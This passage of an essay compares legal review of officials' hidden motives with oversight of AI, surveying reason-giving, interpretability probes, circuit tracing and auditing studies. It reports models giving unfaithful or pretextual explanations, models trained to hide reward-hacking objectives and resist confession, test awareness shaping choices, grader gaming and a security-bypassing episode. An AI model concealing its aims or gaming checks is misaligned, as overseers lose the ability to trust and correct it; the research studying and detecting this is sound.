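Even the government's argument in the census case allowed for some inspection of officials. According to the Federalist Society's page on the case, the government asked the Court whether a judge could order testimony without evidence that the decision-maker had disbelieved the reasons on record, "irreversibly prejudged the issue" or acted on a basis the law forbids. Prejudgment and forbidden purposes each have their own body of law, in which judges examine the decision-maker directly.

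Financial interests are the easiest to police. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a village mayor tried people for possessing alcohol and received a fee only if he convicted them. The Supreme Court reversed a conviction without requiring proof that the fee had swayed him. Opinions are harder to police, because presidents choose agency heads partly for their opinions. *Association of National Advertisers v. FTC* (1979) concerned Michael Pertschuk, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who had publicly attacked television advertising aimed at children before the commission proposed to regulate it. Trade groups sought to disqualify him, and a trial judge agreed, applying a test designed for agencies that decide disputes about particular parties. Under that test, an official is disqualified if a disinterested observer might conclude that the official had partly prejudged the matter.

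The D.C. Circuit reversed. Writing a general rule is closer to legislating than to judging, and the majority thought that officials could not write one without forming views on policy. To disqualify an official, challengers need clear and convincing evidence that he has an "unalterably closed mind" on matters critical to the proceeding. They rarely have it, because even an official who has stated his views in public can usually say that he would still listen.

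Courts go furthest into motive when someone alleges racial discrimination. In 1971 a non-profit developer asked the village of Arlington Heights, Illinois, to rezone 15 acres so that it could build 190 townhouses for people on low and moderate incomes. The village refused. In the Supreme Court's decision in *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), Justice Lewis Powell wrote that a heavier effect on one race does not usually prove a breach of the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Challengers must prove a discriminatory purpose, though it need not be the only purpose or even the main one. They can do so with circumstantial evidence:

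- the effect of the decision, which is enough by itself only in rare and stark cases
- its history, especially earlier official acts with a discriminatory purpose
- the events leading up to it, such as a sudden change of zoning after a town learns of plans for integrated housing
- departures from the usual procedure
- departures from the usual criteria, where factors that the officials normally treat as important favoured the opposite decision
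- minutes, reports and statements by the officials from the time

Powell allowed that officials might have to testify in extraordinary cases, but privilege would often protect them. Almost everything on his list is therefore evidence of what officials were thinking that a court can gather without asking anyone about it. The trial judge had barred questions about why board members voted as they did, and Powell saw no error in that. The developer lost its constitutional claim. The village had zoned the land for single-family houses since 1959 and had followed its normal procedure.

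Under a footnote in Powell's opinion, if challengers prove that race was one motivating factor, the village can still win by showing that it would have made the same decision without that factor. The hospital's staff answered the equivalent question about the gloves by deleting the sentence about the purchasing manager and rerunning the system. A court can't rerun a zoning vote, so it has to work out the answer from documents and history.

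The EU treaties require institutions to state reasons for their acts, and they separately list "misuse of powers" as a ground on which the EU courts can annul an act. In *Fedesa* (1990), the Court of Justice described misuse of powers as acting exclusively or mainly for an end other than the stated one, or to evade a procedure that the treaty prescribes. Evidence of misuse must be objective, relevant and consistent. *Giuffrida v Council* (1976) is one of the few cases in which such a claim clearly succeeded. The Council of the European Communities had held an internal competition for a post and admitted that it aimed to appoint a particular official who was already doing the work, so the Court annulled the appointment.

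In principle, this reaches further than the census ruling. The EU courts in Luxembourg could annul a decision if a hidden purpose outweighed the stated one, whereas Roberts accepted that a genuine stated reason can coexist with unstated ones. In practice, the burden of proof is so heavy that most claims fail, though an admission by the institution helps a great deal.

### Judges' trust since 2025

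Many federal judges have stopped giving the second Trump administration the full benefit of the presumption of regularity. The presumption covers an agency's account of its record as well as its reasons, as Kranz explains in *When Government Gets It Right* (2025). *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025), a running study by the online law and policy journal Just Security, had found over 35 cases by mid-September 2025 in which courts distrusted the government's information or representations, and over 60 by late November. The count was 90 in March 2026, according to Just Security's *What the Presumption of Regularity's Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action*. The count doesn't show what share of suits involved such distrust, and a judge who doubts a factual statement has not necessarily found a pretext.

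*New York v. McMahon*, a challenge to mass layoffs at the Department of Education, is closer to the census case. The government said it wanted to make the department more efficient, but officials had said publicly that the layoffs were meant to shut it down. The judge ordered the department to complete its record, add its decision-making materials and allow a narrow search for evidence outside the record. Challengers in a 2021 environmental case did not get this far. A federal judge in Washington quoted Roberts's line about naivety but found the evidence insufficient.

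The threshold may have dropped less than it seems from the numbers. Just Security points out that officials used to keep evidence of improper motives out of public view. Now the president and senior officials announce their aims while the agencies file technical justifications for the same decisions, so challengers can show a mismatch before seeing any internal emails. The change is partly in the evidence, but some judges, not all of them Democratic appointees, also describe a loss of trust that goes beyond any one case. ProPublica reported that Judge Patrick Schiltz, whom George W. Bush appointed, accused the government of abusing the presumption in a dispute over subpoenas to Minnesota's political leaders.

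The Supreme Court came close to the issue in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 President Donald Trump tried to fire Governor Lisa Cook, citing an allegation that she had made false statements on mortgage documents. Cook's side said the allegation was an excuse to replace her. Solicitor General John Sauer replied that the presumption of regularity keeps courts from probing a president's subjective motives. Both parties have faced accusations of this kind, and the Volokh Conspiracy's *The Presumption of Regularity Returns to SCOTUS* (2026) discussed Cook's alongside the claim that the Biden administration had wanted Trump indicted.

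The Court voted five to four to leave Cook in office while the litigation continued. Roberts wrote that the key issue in such a removal is whether the alleged cause truly implies unfitness for the post or the president is just trying to get a "more congenial" replacement. He also repeated the line about naivety. Thomas, dissenting again, would have presumed that the president's reasons were valid.

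Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court's Rejection of the "Presumption of Regularity"* reads this as permission to examine a president's motives. Adrian Vermeule, a law professor who dislikes the result, reads it much the same way and objects to the majority's "rather casual endorsement of pretext review". The article acknowledges but does not favour a narrower reading, in which the Court may have required only a serious cause for removal, so that a president could not use a trivial one as cover. A judge can apply that rule by looking at the charge.

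The narrower reading fits the result better. The Court ruled for Cook because she had not received proper notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, so it did not have to decide why Trump wanted to remove her. Just Security notes that the Court has also repeatedly granted the administration temporary relief in other cases despite claims of irregular conduct.

Judges usually look behind an agency's stated reasons in stages. They start by trusting the agency. If something specific makes them suspicious, they order it to complete its record, then they may admit outside documents and testimony from subordinates. They turn to the person who made the decision last, and Ross never had to testify. Challengers need some evidence of a hidden motive before they can search for more. The second memo Ross filed provided that evidence, as did statements by the officials behind the Education Department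 layoffs. An official who had kept to one story and written fewer emails might have given the judge nothing to act on. Anyone setting a comparable threshold for AI would face the same problem.

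## The case for judging the reasoning an AI presents

The case for reviewing an AI's reasoning builds on the comparison between AI systems and agencies. Caputo points out that courts can check whether an agency gave reasons and considered the whole record even when they can't judge whether it decided correctly. He thinks such process requirements can partly make up for an overseer's lack of understanding, and he would apply them to AI systems that help govern other AI.

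One of Caputo's examples is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A company has a limited number of testers, and an AI might be better than its managers at deciding where to assign them. Caputo would let the AI assign them if it explains its choices and a person approves any very large shift. He would also require AI systems that help write rules to consider and answer public comments, as agencies must. He claims only that such reasons would give a partial guarantee. He thinks chain-of-thought monitoring and interpretability research could add to it, and might eventually give people more assurance about an AI than courts get about officials.

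Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, argue that giving reasons serves two functions. It makes decisions legitimate by helping overseers and by respecting the people affected as rational beings. It also partly makes up for the public's inability to watch its agents decide in real time. The law applies it to corporations and trustees as well as government agencies, and they suggest it as a model for overseeing AI systems that "defy human understanding". They concede that chain-of-thought monitoring and similar methods are often unreliable and fail to capture the reasons for a system's outputs. They would therefore require AI systems to give "legally valid justifications", as people expect of human decision-makers. A justification can be legally valid whether or not it describes the computation behind the decision.

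### Justifications and causes

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield gave this idea its clearest defence in *Explanation and justification* in 2021. Canada was then considering a bill that would let people demand an explanation of automated decisions about them, and European Union law already suggested a similar right, but neither defined "explanation". Hadfield argued that computer scientists were mostly supplying the wrong kind of explanation.

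Suppose a bank puts a loan officer in an MRI scanner while she considers an application. The scan might show that a certain brain region was instrumental in her refusal. Even if that is true, Hadfield wrote, it is neither a good nor a bad reason for refusing the loan: "it's merely a cause". The applicant wants to know whether the decision followed the rules for lending. Lenders may turn down unprofitable loans, so "We decided it wasn't profitable to lend to you" is a valid justification. Refusing because of the applicant's race is invalid, and so is refusing because the officer lost a poker game played with loan applications as chips. A technical account of how a model weighed its variables gives the applicant too much detail and does not connect it to any rule. Gillis and Simons likewise argue that justification should guide the governance of algorithmic decisions, and that the right form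 of explanation depends on who is justifying what to whom.

Hadfield accepts that causes matter when a rule makes them matter, and her own examples show how often that happens. The refusals over race and poker are invalid because of what caused them. A bank that refused a loan for either reason could still tell the applicant that the loan was unprofitable, and that might even be true. Hadfield relies on institutions to expose such cases. When a doctor's decision goes wrong, colleagues, licensing bodies and malpractice courts can demand reasons and test them. She and her colleagues were also exploring a licence that would permit the use of an automated system only if human managers could adequately justify its decisions.

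Sometimes, though, a reviewer can see what is wrong with an AI's decision by reading the reason given for it, without studying the software. Arvind Salem's essay *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes an algorithm from a software company that Arkansas hired in 2016 to automate its assessments of disabled patients. The algorithm cut one amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems".

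### The argument premise by premise

Together, these proposals suggest an argument with three premises:

1. An overseer can check good reasons without trusting whoever gave them.
2. Checking reasons is easier than producing them, so an overseer with less expertise can do it.
3. People can contest stated reasons, appeal against them and use them again in later cases.

If all three hold, oversight can work without anyone reading the decision-maker's mind.

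The reasons given for one decision can also be used to guide and check later ones. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes a judge's reasons as information for future decision-makers, who treat the case as precedent. The hospital could use its glove memos in a similar way. If one month's memo puts delivery time ahead of tear rates and the next month's reverses the order, staff can ask why. An auditor who compares fifty memos may find that the standard changes whenever supplier A would otherwise lose. That would be good evidence of favouritism, found by reading the memos alone. This comparison works only if the memos state their standards precisely enough to contradict one another. A memo that says the system "balanced cost and reliability" is too vague.

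### A proof from an untrusted author

Mathematics offers the best case for checking reasons without trusting their author. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers generally do the checking because there are so many steps.

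On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on four grounds:

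- The statement is the right one. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the version in Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in Lean.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
- The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem Alpöge had proved with the one in Mathlib, and found that they matched.
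- The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof had 175,187 modules and that its main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. One checker checked the whole export in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran these checks with an AI coding tool, but nobody has to trust him or the tool, since other people can repeat them.

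The AI's motives made no difference to the checking. The 17 million lines do not record how the AI found the proof, and they would be just as valid if it had stumbled on the answer or had been trying to impress someone. The checkers also did not need to wait for mathematicians to understand the argument. When the communities certified the proof, they were still looking forward to work that would explain its new ideas.

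People worried that AI authors might cheat, and they responded by improving the checkers. A Lean proof counts only if a small core program, the kernel, accepts it. In 2026, the number of bugs found in the kernel and other checkers briefly spiked. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit such a bug to avoid writing the proof it had been asked for, though he had not seen one try unless someone told it to. Lean's developers encouraged people to build more independent checkers, and Breitner built one that comes with a proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false theorem. For the Riemann hypothesis, the checkers also worked on an inert copy of the proof, out of reach of any malicious code in the original.

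Even a perfect proof checker can confirm a different claim from the one a paper makes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post from eight days before the Riemann proof, warned readers to run some tests before relying on AI-generated Lean code. OpenAI had recently released hundreds of mathematics papers, many with such code attached. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, the post reported 290 theorems with Lean code. For around 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper claimed to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code was only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could have wrongly concluded that the main result had been checked.

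### Policy choices, risk estimates and missing facts

Few of the decisions that people want to hand to AI resemble a proof. A proof follows rules of inference that logicians agreed on in advance, but a hospital has no agreed rule for how many torn gloves are worth a day's delay. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, calls this normative uncertainty, meaning that someone can know all the facts and still not know what they ought to do. When an AI makes a policy judgment, a reviewer can check its facts and whether its choice is within reasonable bounds. But several choices will usually pass, as both glove suppliers would, so something unstated could decide between them.

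A risk estimate is more likely to have a right answer, but the reviewer can rarely look it up. If a system puts the chance of an accident at 1% and no accident happens, the true risk might still have been 10%. A biased system can also skew an estimate through many small choices. Suppose it multiplies five factors and sets each one 20% too low, while staying within the range experts would defend. The result will be about a third of what it should be (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and a reviewer who checks the factors one at a time will pass them all. The reviewer could do better by recalculating with the middle of each range, or by comparing a few hundred of the system's estimates with what happened. That comparison is of little use for catastrophes, because too few happen.

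An omission is even harder to catch. A proof checker stops at a missing step, but leaving out a fact can make a memo more persuasive. If the glove memo leaves out that B's gloves tear less often, every remaining sentence is true and the case for A looks stronger. The auditor has to know about the tear rates from another source to notice the omission. In *State Farm*, the judges could see that the agency had not considered an airbag rule, since airbags were part of the policy it was cancelling and its opponents had a strong incentive to point out the omission.

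An overseer who wants the same protection can't let the AI choose the record. Someone else should log what the system retrieved and read, and people with a reason to object, such as supplier B, should be able to see the file and reply. Outside mathematics, checking reasons without trusting their author requires an independent record and an opponent as well as a careful reader. Experiments are needed to find out how often careful readers can spot a well-written bad argument.

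### Making the stated reasons do the work

Some alignment researchers want to make an AI system's everyday reasoning more like a proof by supervising how the system produces it as well as grading the answers. In a demanding version of this idea, people must be able to follow the reasoning, it must include everything that mattered, and the conclusion must come from the stated steps. Hadfield asks for this last condition only where a rule makes causes matter, and nothing guarantees it in ordinary chains of thought.

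Developers can try to build it in by splitting a task into small steps and hiding the wider context from each one. For the gloves, three separate calls to the model would extract the prices, the delivery times and the tear rates. A final call would receive only the resulting table and choose a supplier. The manager's sentence could not affect the choice, because no step would receive it. An auditor could open any step and compare its input with its output, without studying the model's activations.

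Some tasks don't divide so neatly, and a system that works in isolated steps may do worse than one that is given everything at once, which would tempt its users to switch. In the final call, the model still has to weigh price against reliability, and its training influences every step. If it had learned to favour well-known brands, hiding the manager's sentence would not help, though replacing the suppliers' names with letters might.

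### The safeguards around human officials

Salem accepts that human decision-makers are black boxes to courts, too. The Environmental Protection Agency might let costs influence its national air-quality standards, which the Clean Air Act forbids, and then write an explanation that never mentions costs. Courts can't see this happen, so they police the agency's procedures as a proxy for good reasoning.

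Salem gives two reasons for not extending this workaround to AI. Courts adopted it because agencies have to rely on imperfect humans, but agencies don't have to use AI. Human officials also work under safeguards that encourage candour. They swear an oath, civil-service and whistleblower laws protect staff who speak frankly, and the Freedom of Information Act gives outsiders a way to obtain documents.

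The argument from necessity is only partly convincing. An agency that can't get an adequate account from an AI system can give the work to a person, but the reasons that person gives may also be false. The agency has to compare how the AI system and the person would work in practice, with the checks available for each.

This makes the safeguards more important. In the census case, Ross's explanation would have survived without the internal emails and his subordinates' sworn testimony.

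Some of those safeguards still cover the people around an AI system. Someone wrote the sentence about the purchasing manager into the hospital's instructions. In a government agency, that person would be an official with colleagues who might object and emails that a court might demand. An auditor can also log every document an AI system reads, and can rerun a decision a thousand times with one detail changed, which no official would put up with. (Rerunning the decision is already a form of inspection.)

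These substitutes work less well for a bias that a model picked up in training, because a whistleblower has no written instruction to report. Salem notes that vendors' licence terms often prevent agencies from seeing the design and training data of the systems they buy, and that the data may include racist remarks from social media. Amazon once tried to build a model to pick out the best job applicants and found that it penalized CVs containing the word "women's", though nobody had told it to prefer men. The company scrapped the project because it could not guarantee that the model was free of other biases.

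### Does Chenery require faithful reasons?

A further objection is that courts themselves demand more than plausible reasons. Ping argues in *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results* (2026) that an AI tool for US agencies should, at a minimum, make decisions that fit the evidence, explain them in enough detail for someone to reproduce the result, and give explanations that are faithful to the process the model actually followed. Ping bases the demand for faithfulness on the first *Chenery* decision, which bars after-the-fact reasons. Caputo similarly writes that agencies must give their true reasons.

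*Chenery* requires less than that, because its rule concerns who gives a reason and when, not whether the reason actually produced the result. An official who reads an AI's memo, agrees with it and adopts its reasons when making the decision has complied, however the model arrived at the memo. The census case supports Ping's demand better, since Roberts insisted on genuine reasons, but he was discussing the Secretary's reasons, not a tool's.

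This reply assumes that the official really weighs the memo. Ping warns of automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system instead of looking for more information. A plausible explanation can make this bias worse, even if it has little to do with the real reason. An official who signs whatever the system recommends has no independent reasons to put on record. In effect, the model has made the decision, and its memo may be no better than the arguments that lawyers supply for an agency in court. The memo is most like those arguments when staff ask a system to explain an answer it has already given.

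Human judges might also fail Ping's test of faithfulness. Cox argues that their opinions are often incomplete and don't match the actual reasons for their decisions, even when the judges know those reasons and the reasons are good. For example, a judge might think one theory of a case is more likely to be right but follow another because being wrong about it would do less harm. Her opinion might then defend only the theory she followed. Cox concludes that requiring faithful explanations gives no reason to prefer even a well-behaved judge to a machine.

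A gap between an AI's stated and actual reasons can be harmful even though people don't always explain themselves faithfully either. Judges differ in their unstated preferences, and an appeal takes a case to different judges. But when many offices use the same model, the same unstated preference can affect decisions in all of them.

### When the overseer cannot follow the reasons

All of these replies assume that someone can judge the reasons an AI gives. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) considers what happens when an AI is far more capable than its overseers, starting from how democracies control central banks. A central bank publishes minutes, its leaders testify to legislators, and politicians can eventually replace them. Weakness in one check need not spread to the others. If the minutes are uninformative, legislators can still ask questions, and a governor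 who answers badly may lose the job. But these checks work only because legislators and their economists can tell for themselves whether inflation is on target and whether the testimony makes sense.

Rost argues that a radically more capable AI would weaken all three checks together, because each depends on overseers being able to judge the AI's performance independently. Publishing the AI's reasoning and having it answer questions would not help people who couldn't follow the reasoning. They might not know when to penalize the AI, and it might be able to evade the penalty. It could also anticipate and influence the measures people use to judge its record.

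The Riemann proof is a partial answer. The checkers accepted an argument that mathematicians had yet to explain, so people can still review an AI's reasoning despite a large gap in ability if they have a test that doesn't rely on their own understanding. Most policy questions have no such test. Rost is also analysing a hypothetical case in which one superintelligent system holds public authority, and acknowledges that several systems checking one another might do better.

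Rost distinguishes opacity, where people lack the tools to see an AI's reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where they could see all of it and still not understand it. Better interpretability tools could remove opacity, but an overseer who can't follow an AI's reasoning even with full access gains little from inspecting it.

Rost's objection is most serious for the proposal by Kolt and colleagues, who recommend legally valid justifications even for AI systems that people can no longer oversee directly, but someone still has to decide whether a justification is valid. Administrative law also offers the option of delegating less. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and an agency can settle a question of major importance only if Congress explicitly authorizes it.

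Caputo suggests similar limits for AI. People might have to design critical risk thresholds and the rules for autonomous military AI themselves, or closely direct any AI that does so. In other cases, an AI could do the technical work of proposing when a company should run a full risk evaluation, and an accountable person would decide whether to accept the proposal. This approval adds a check only if the person understands the proposal well enough to recognize a reason to refuse it.

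## The case for inspecting the AI itself

Suppose a government claims examiner turns down an application for disability benefits and writes that the medical evidence was too weak. Nobody can check whether that was why she refused. Her account may be incomplete or written to survive an appeal, and even if she is honest, she may be wrong about her own reasons. Caputo uses this example to argue that courts review the reasons officials give because they cannot review the reasoning that led to the decision. The paperwork makes officials accountable for "what experts say they did, not for what they actually did", and experienced officials learn to write paperwork that passes review.

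Researchers can examine the inside of an AI model in ways that nobody can examine a brain. Caputo therefore thinks that overseers of AI might eventually be able to do the kind of review that courts gave up on, and he describes procedure as a second-best replacement for it. Procedure is also slow. The Environmental Protection Agency recently took three years to change one number in its fine-particle pollution standard, and had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page preamble to do it. If inspection could reliably show that an AI system had relied only on lawful considerations, Caputo would relax the procedures that exist only because nobody could check a decision-maker's reasoning, but keep those that let the public take part.

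### What changes if an overseer can look inside

Opacity is only part of the reason for the courts' rule. Secretary Wallace did answer questions about how he had read the stockyard record, and Frankfurter objected that nobody should have asked them. But opacity explains why a court gains so little by asking. An official's testimony gives the judge a second account, but the judge can't compare either account with what happened in the official's head.

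The overseer of an AI system can rerun a decision and alter the model's activations during the rerun. They also don't need an opening like Ross's second memo to start, so a hospital could routinely inspect every fiftieth glove decision.

Caputo suggests that such an inspection might find, for example, a pattern of activations associated with deception or pretext, or evidence that a model really was reasoning about an alternative proposed in a public comment. Inspection of this kind would go further than the review in *State Farm*. If the safety agency had added a paragraph dismissing airbags, the judges could have assessed the paragraph, but they could not have told whether anyone had considered airbags before writing it.

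Because many offices may rely on the same model, a hidden bias in it matters more than one examiner's prejudice. It is also better value to look for, since a bias that an auditor finds in the model is likely to be present in every copy. (The manager's sentence is different, since it affects only the hospital that wrote it.)

### Reading, tracing and altering a computation

The simplest tool for inspection is a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. Suppose the hospital's auditor wants to detect when the system has registered that the manager prefers a supplier. The auditor collects 1,000 requests, half of which mention such a preference, runs them through the model, and records the activations at one layer after the last word of each request. Each record is a list of several thousand numbers, *a*. The probe has a matching list of weights, *w*, and a constant,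 *b*, and it calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

where w·a means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until p is close to 1 for requests that mention a preference and close to 0 for the rest. The auditor then tests the probe on new requests with different wording, in case it has only learned to spot a phrase.

A good probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model used it. This probe would give a high reading even if the model had represented the manager's taste and then chosen the gloves entirely on price.

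To find out what the model did with the information, an auditor has to trace the computation. Individual neurons are poor units for this, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced part of the network with a more readable stand-in trained to imitate it. The stand-in is made of features, which are units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognizable concept. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. They traced a response in four steps:

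1. They ran the prompt and noted which features were active.
2. They labelled each feature by reading passages of text that activate it.
3. They calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output, and drew the contributions as a network of arrows called an attribution graph.
4. They removed the minor contributions and grouped features with similar meanings.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" together to "Austin". It also had a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin".

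An attribution graph describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues intervened in the original. They suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is like deleting the sentence about the purchasing manager to see whether the recommendation changes, but an intervention on activations can also test a factor that the written reasoning leaves out. For example, if training had biased the glove system toward well-known brands and its reasoning never mentioned this, researchers might still find a feature to suppress.

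### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that it used two routes at once. One estimated the rough size of the answer, at about 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorized table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the two routes gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1, and add the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same features. They suggest that the model learned its own way of adding during training, but learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written.

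Like the glove memo, the explanation is adequate but not operative. It proves that the answer is 95, which is enough for someone who only wants the right sum. But it would mislead someone who wanted to predict the model's mistakes, because a person who forgets to carry makes different mistakes from a system that combines an estimate with a last digit.

On a harder problem, the model gave something closer to a pretext. It had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the prompt mentioned that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph indicated that it got this figure by dividing the user's answer by 5. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5" moved the response away from 0.8.

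An auditor could have caught this without seeing the model's activations, by changing the user's suggested answer. When the researchers did so, the written working changed to reach the new answer. The graph also showed how the hint had its effect, but it could not show why the model attended to the hint, because the method takes the model's attention patterns (which control how it moves information between words) as given. Lindsey and colleagues note that they chose these prompts with a clear guess about what they would find. An auditor with no idea what is wrong would have a harder task.

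### Searching for a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues set that harder task in 2025. AI companies often train a language model using a reward model, a second system that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the biases and penalized it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit listed biases that had not been part of this second training, such as supposedly higher scores for poems that end with a rhyme about the poem itself. This suggested that it had acquired a general aim of doing what reward models score highly, not just a set of habits.

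Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The result shows that auditors can uncover an aim that a model has learned to conceal. It is weaker evidence for reading activations in particular, because the same experiment introduced a technique that needs no access to them. The auditor prompts the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to conceal its aim in its own replies may reveal more when it writes as the user.

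Lindsey and colleagues later looked inside the same model, this time knowing its objective. One feature had been active almost only in text about the fictional study. It was also active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one when they removed the dialogue formatting. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of a rhyme about the poem from about 48% to 12%. After a question about law schools, suppression cut the share of responses telling users to call the emergency services from 42% to 6%, and the share telling them to vote from 56% to 0%.

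The bias features pushed the model towards suggesting chocolate as a soup ingredient, but stronger, unrelated pathways led to the same answer. The model had apparently learned this habit separately, in addition to the general aim, so it might still suggest chocolate after an auditor found and removed the aim.

*AuditBench* is a larger test of what auditors can find without knowing the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to instil each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess it, which made 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

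The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation, and in 52% to 58% with the best tools, which did not read or alter activations. These tools used another model to write many varied prompts that made the target continue a piece of raw text, play the part of the user, or continue from opening words the auditor had written for it. Tools that read or altered activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the tougher training against confession.

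One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. None of the activation-based tools helped find it. But when the agent made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they were from Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

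These numbers count against reading activations as the main way to search for unknown problems, at least with the tools of early 2026. They count less against the general case for inspecting the AI itself, because the successful tools all look for what a model does when its behavior isn't adjusted to avoid detection, and none relies on judging the reasons the model gives.

The results may also understate how well the tools that use activations work, because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it often failed to use the evidence it had. In one set of runs, the hidden behaviour was faking solutions to programming tests. A tool that breaks activations down into features pointed to competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code. Real cases may be harder, though, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained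 each behaviour in deliberately, and such narrow training leaves traces that may be easier to find than those of a behaviour that emerged by itself.

### Monitoring activations in current models

Since then, researchers have made activations easier to read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so a description that leaves out too much scores poorly.

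Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The descriptions revealed cases where the model registered that it was being tested without saying so, and the researchers corroborated this with independent methods. In a separate exercise, agents with the tool were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without it, and they could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

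The descriptions bring back part of the problem that inspection was meant to solve, because they are fluent text from a language model and may be wrong. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward truth, so a description could contain false details as well as the information the second copy needs. An auditor should treat each description as a lead to confirm by intervening.

Anthropic has also monitored activations on a large scale during training, as described in its system card (a safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work, an automated system flagged transcripts in which a feature reached the 99th percentile of its activity. Investigators used the flags to find episodes of manipulation and bypassing security. In one episode, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as the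 model proposed to empty some files instead of deleting them. The label comes from the kind of text that activates the feature and is no evidence that the model felt guilty, but it helped a person find a workaround worth examining.

The technology firm Digital Applied (2026) summarized results from the system card for Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model. The results came from coding tasks where the model had a good chance of gaming its grader. In about 24% of training episodes on these tasks, the model's activations indicated that it had registered it was being graded, but it almost never said so in writing. This affected how the model presented its work, for example by hedging, but not the code itself. Someone reading only the model's text would have missed nearly all of these episodes, though that might not matter to someone who only needed working code.

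*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, interpretability readouts linked the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made. For three earlier models, the figure ranged from 32% to 36%. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts showed this link.

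This may be the strongest current evidence that inspection finds factors that affected the model's choices but are missing from the text. However, cheema identifies an important gap. Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the recognition changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it improved or worsened it. A judge's opinion that a readout is connected to a choice is also weaker evidence than an experiment. The direct test would be to suppress the recognition, run the same scenarios again and count how many choices change.

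### Deception, missing evidence and right answers

A general-purpose detector for deception would be more useful than a probe for one manager's preference, but it is much harder to validate. Training it requires examples correctly labelled as deceptive. Researchers can instruct a model to lie, but the activations may differ from those behind an unprompted lie. They can also collect false statements, though many will be honest mistakes.

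Sheshadri and colleagues ran into a related problem when they altered models' activations in a direction calculated from pairs of honest and dishonest responses. The altered models often falsely admitted to misbehaviour. The agent pursued these confessions, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. Auditors will usually do better testing for a specific factor, such as the manager's preference, because they can add and remove it and see whether the tool responds.

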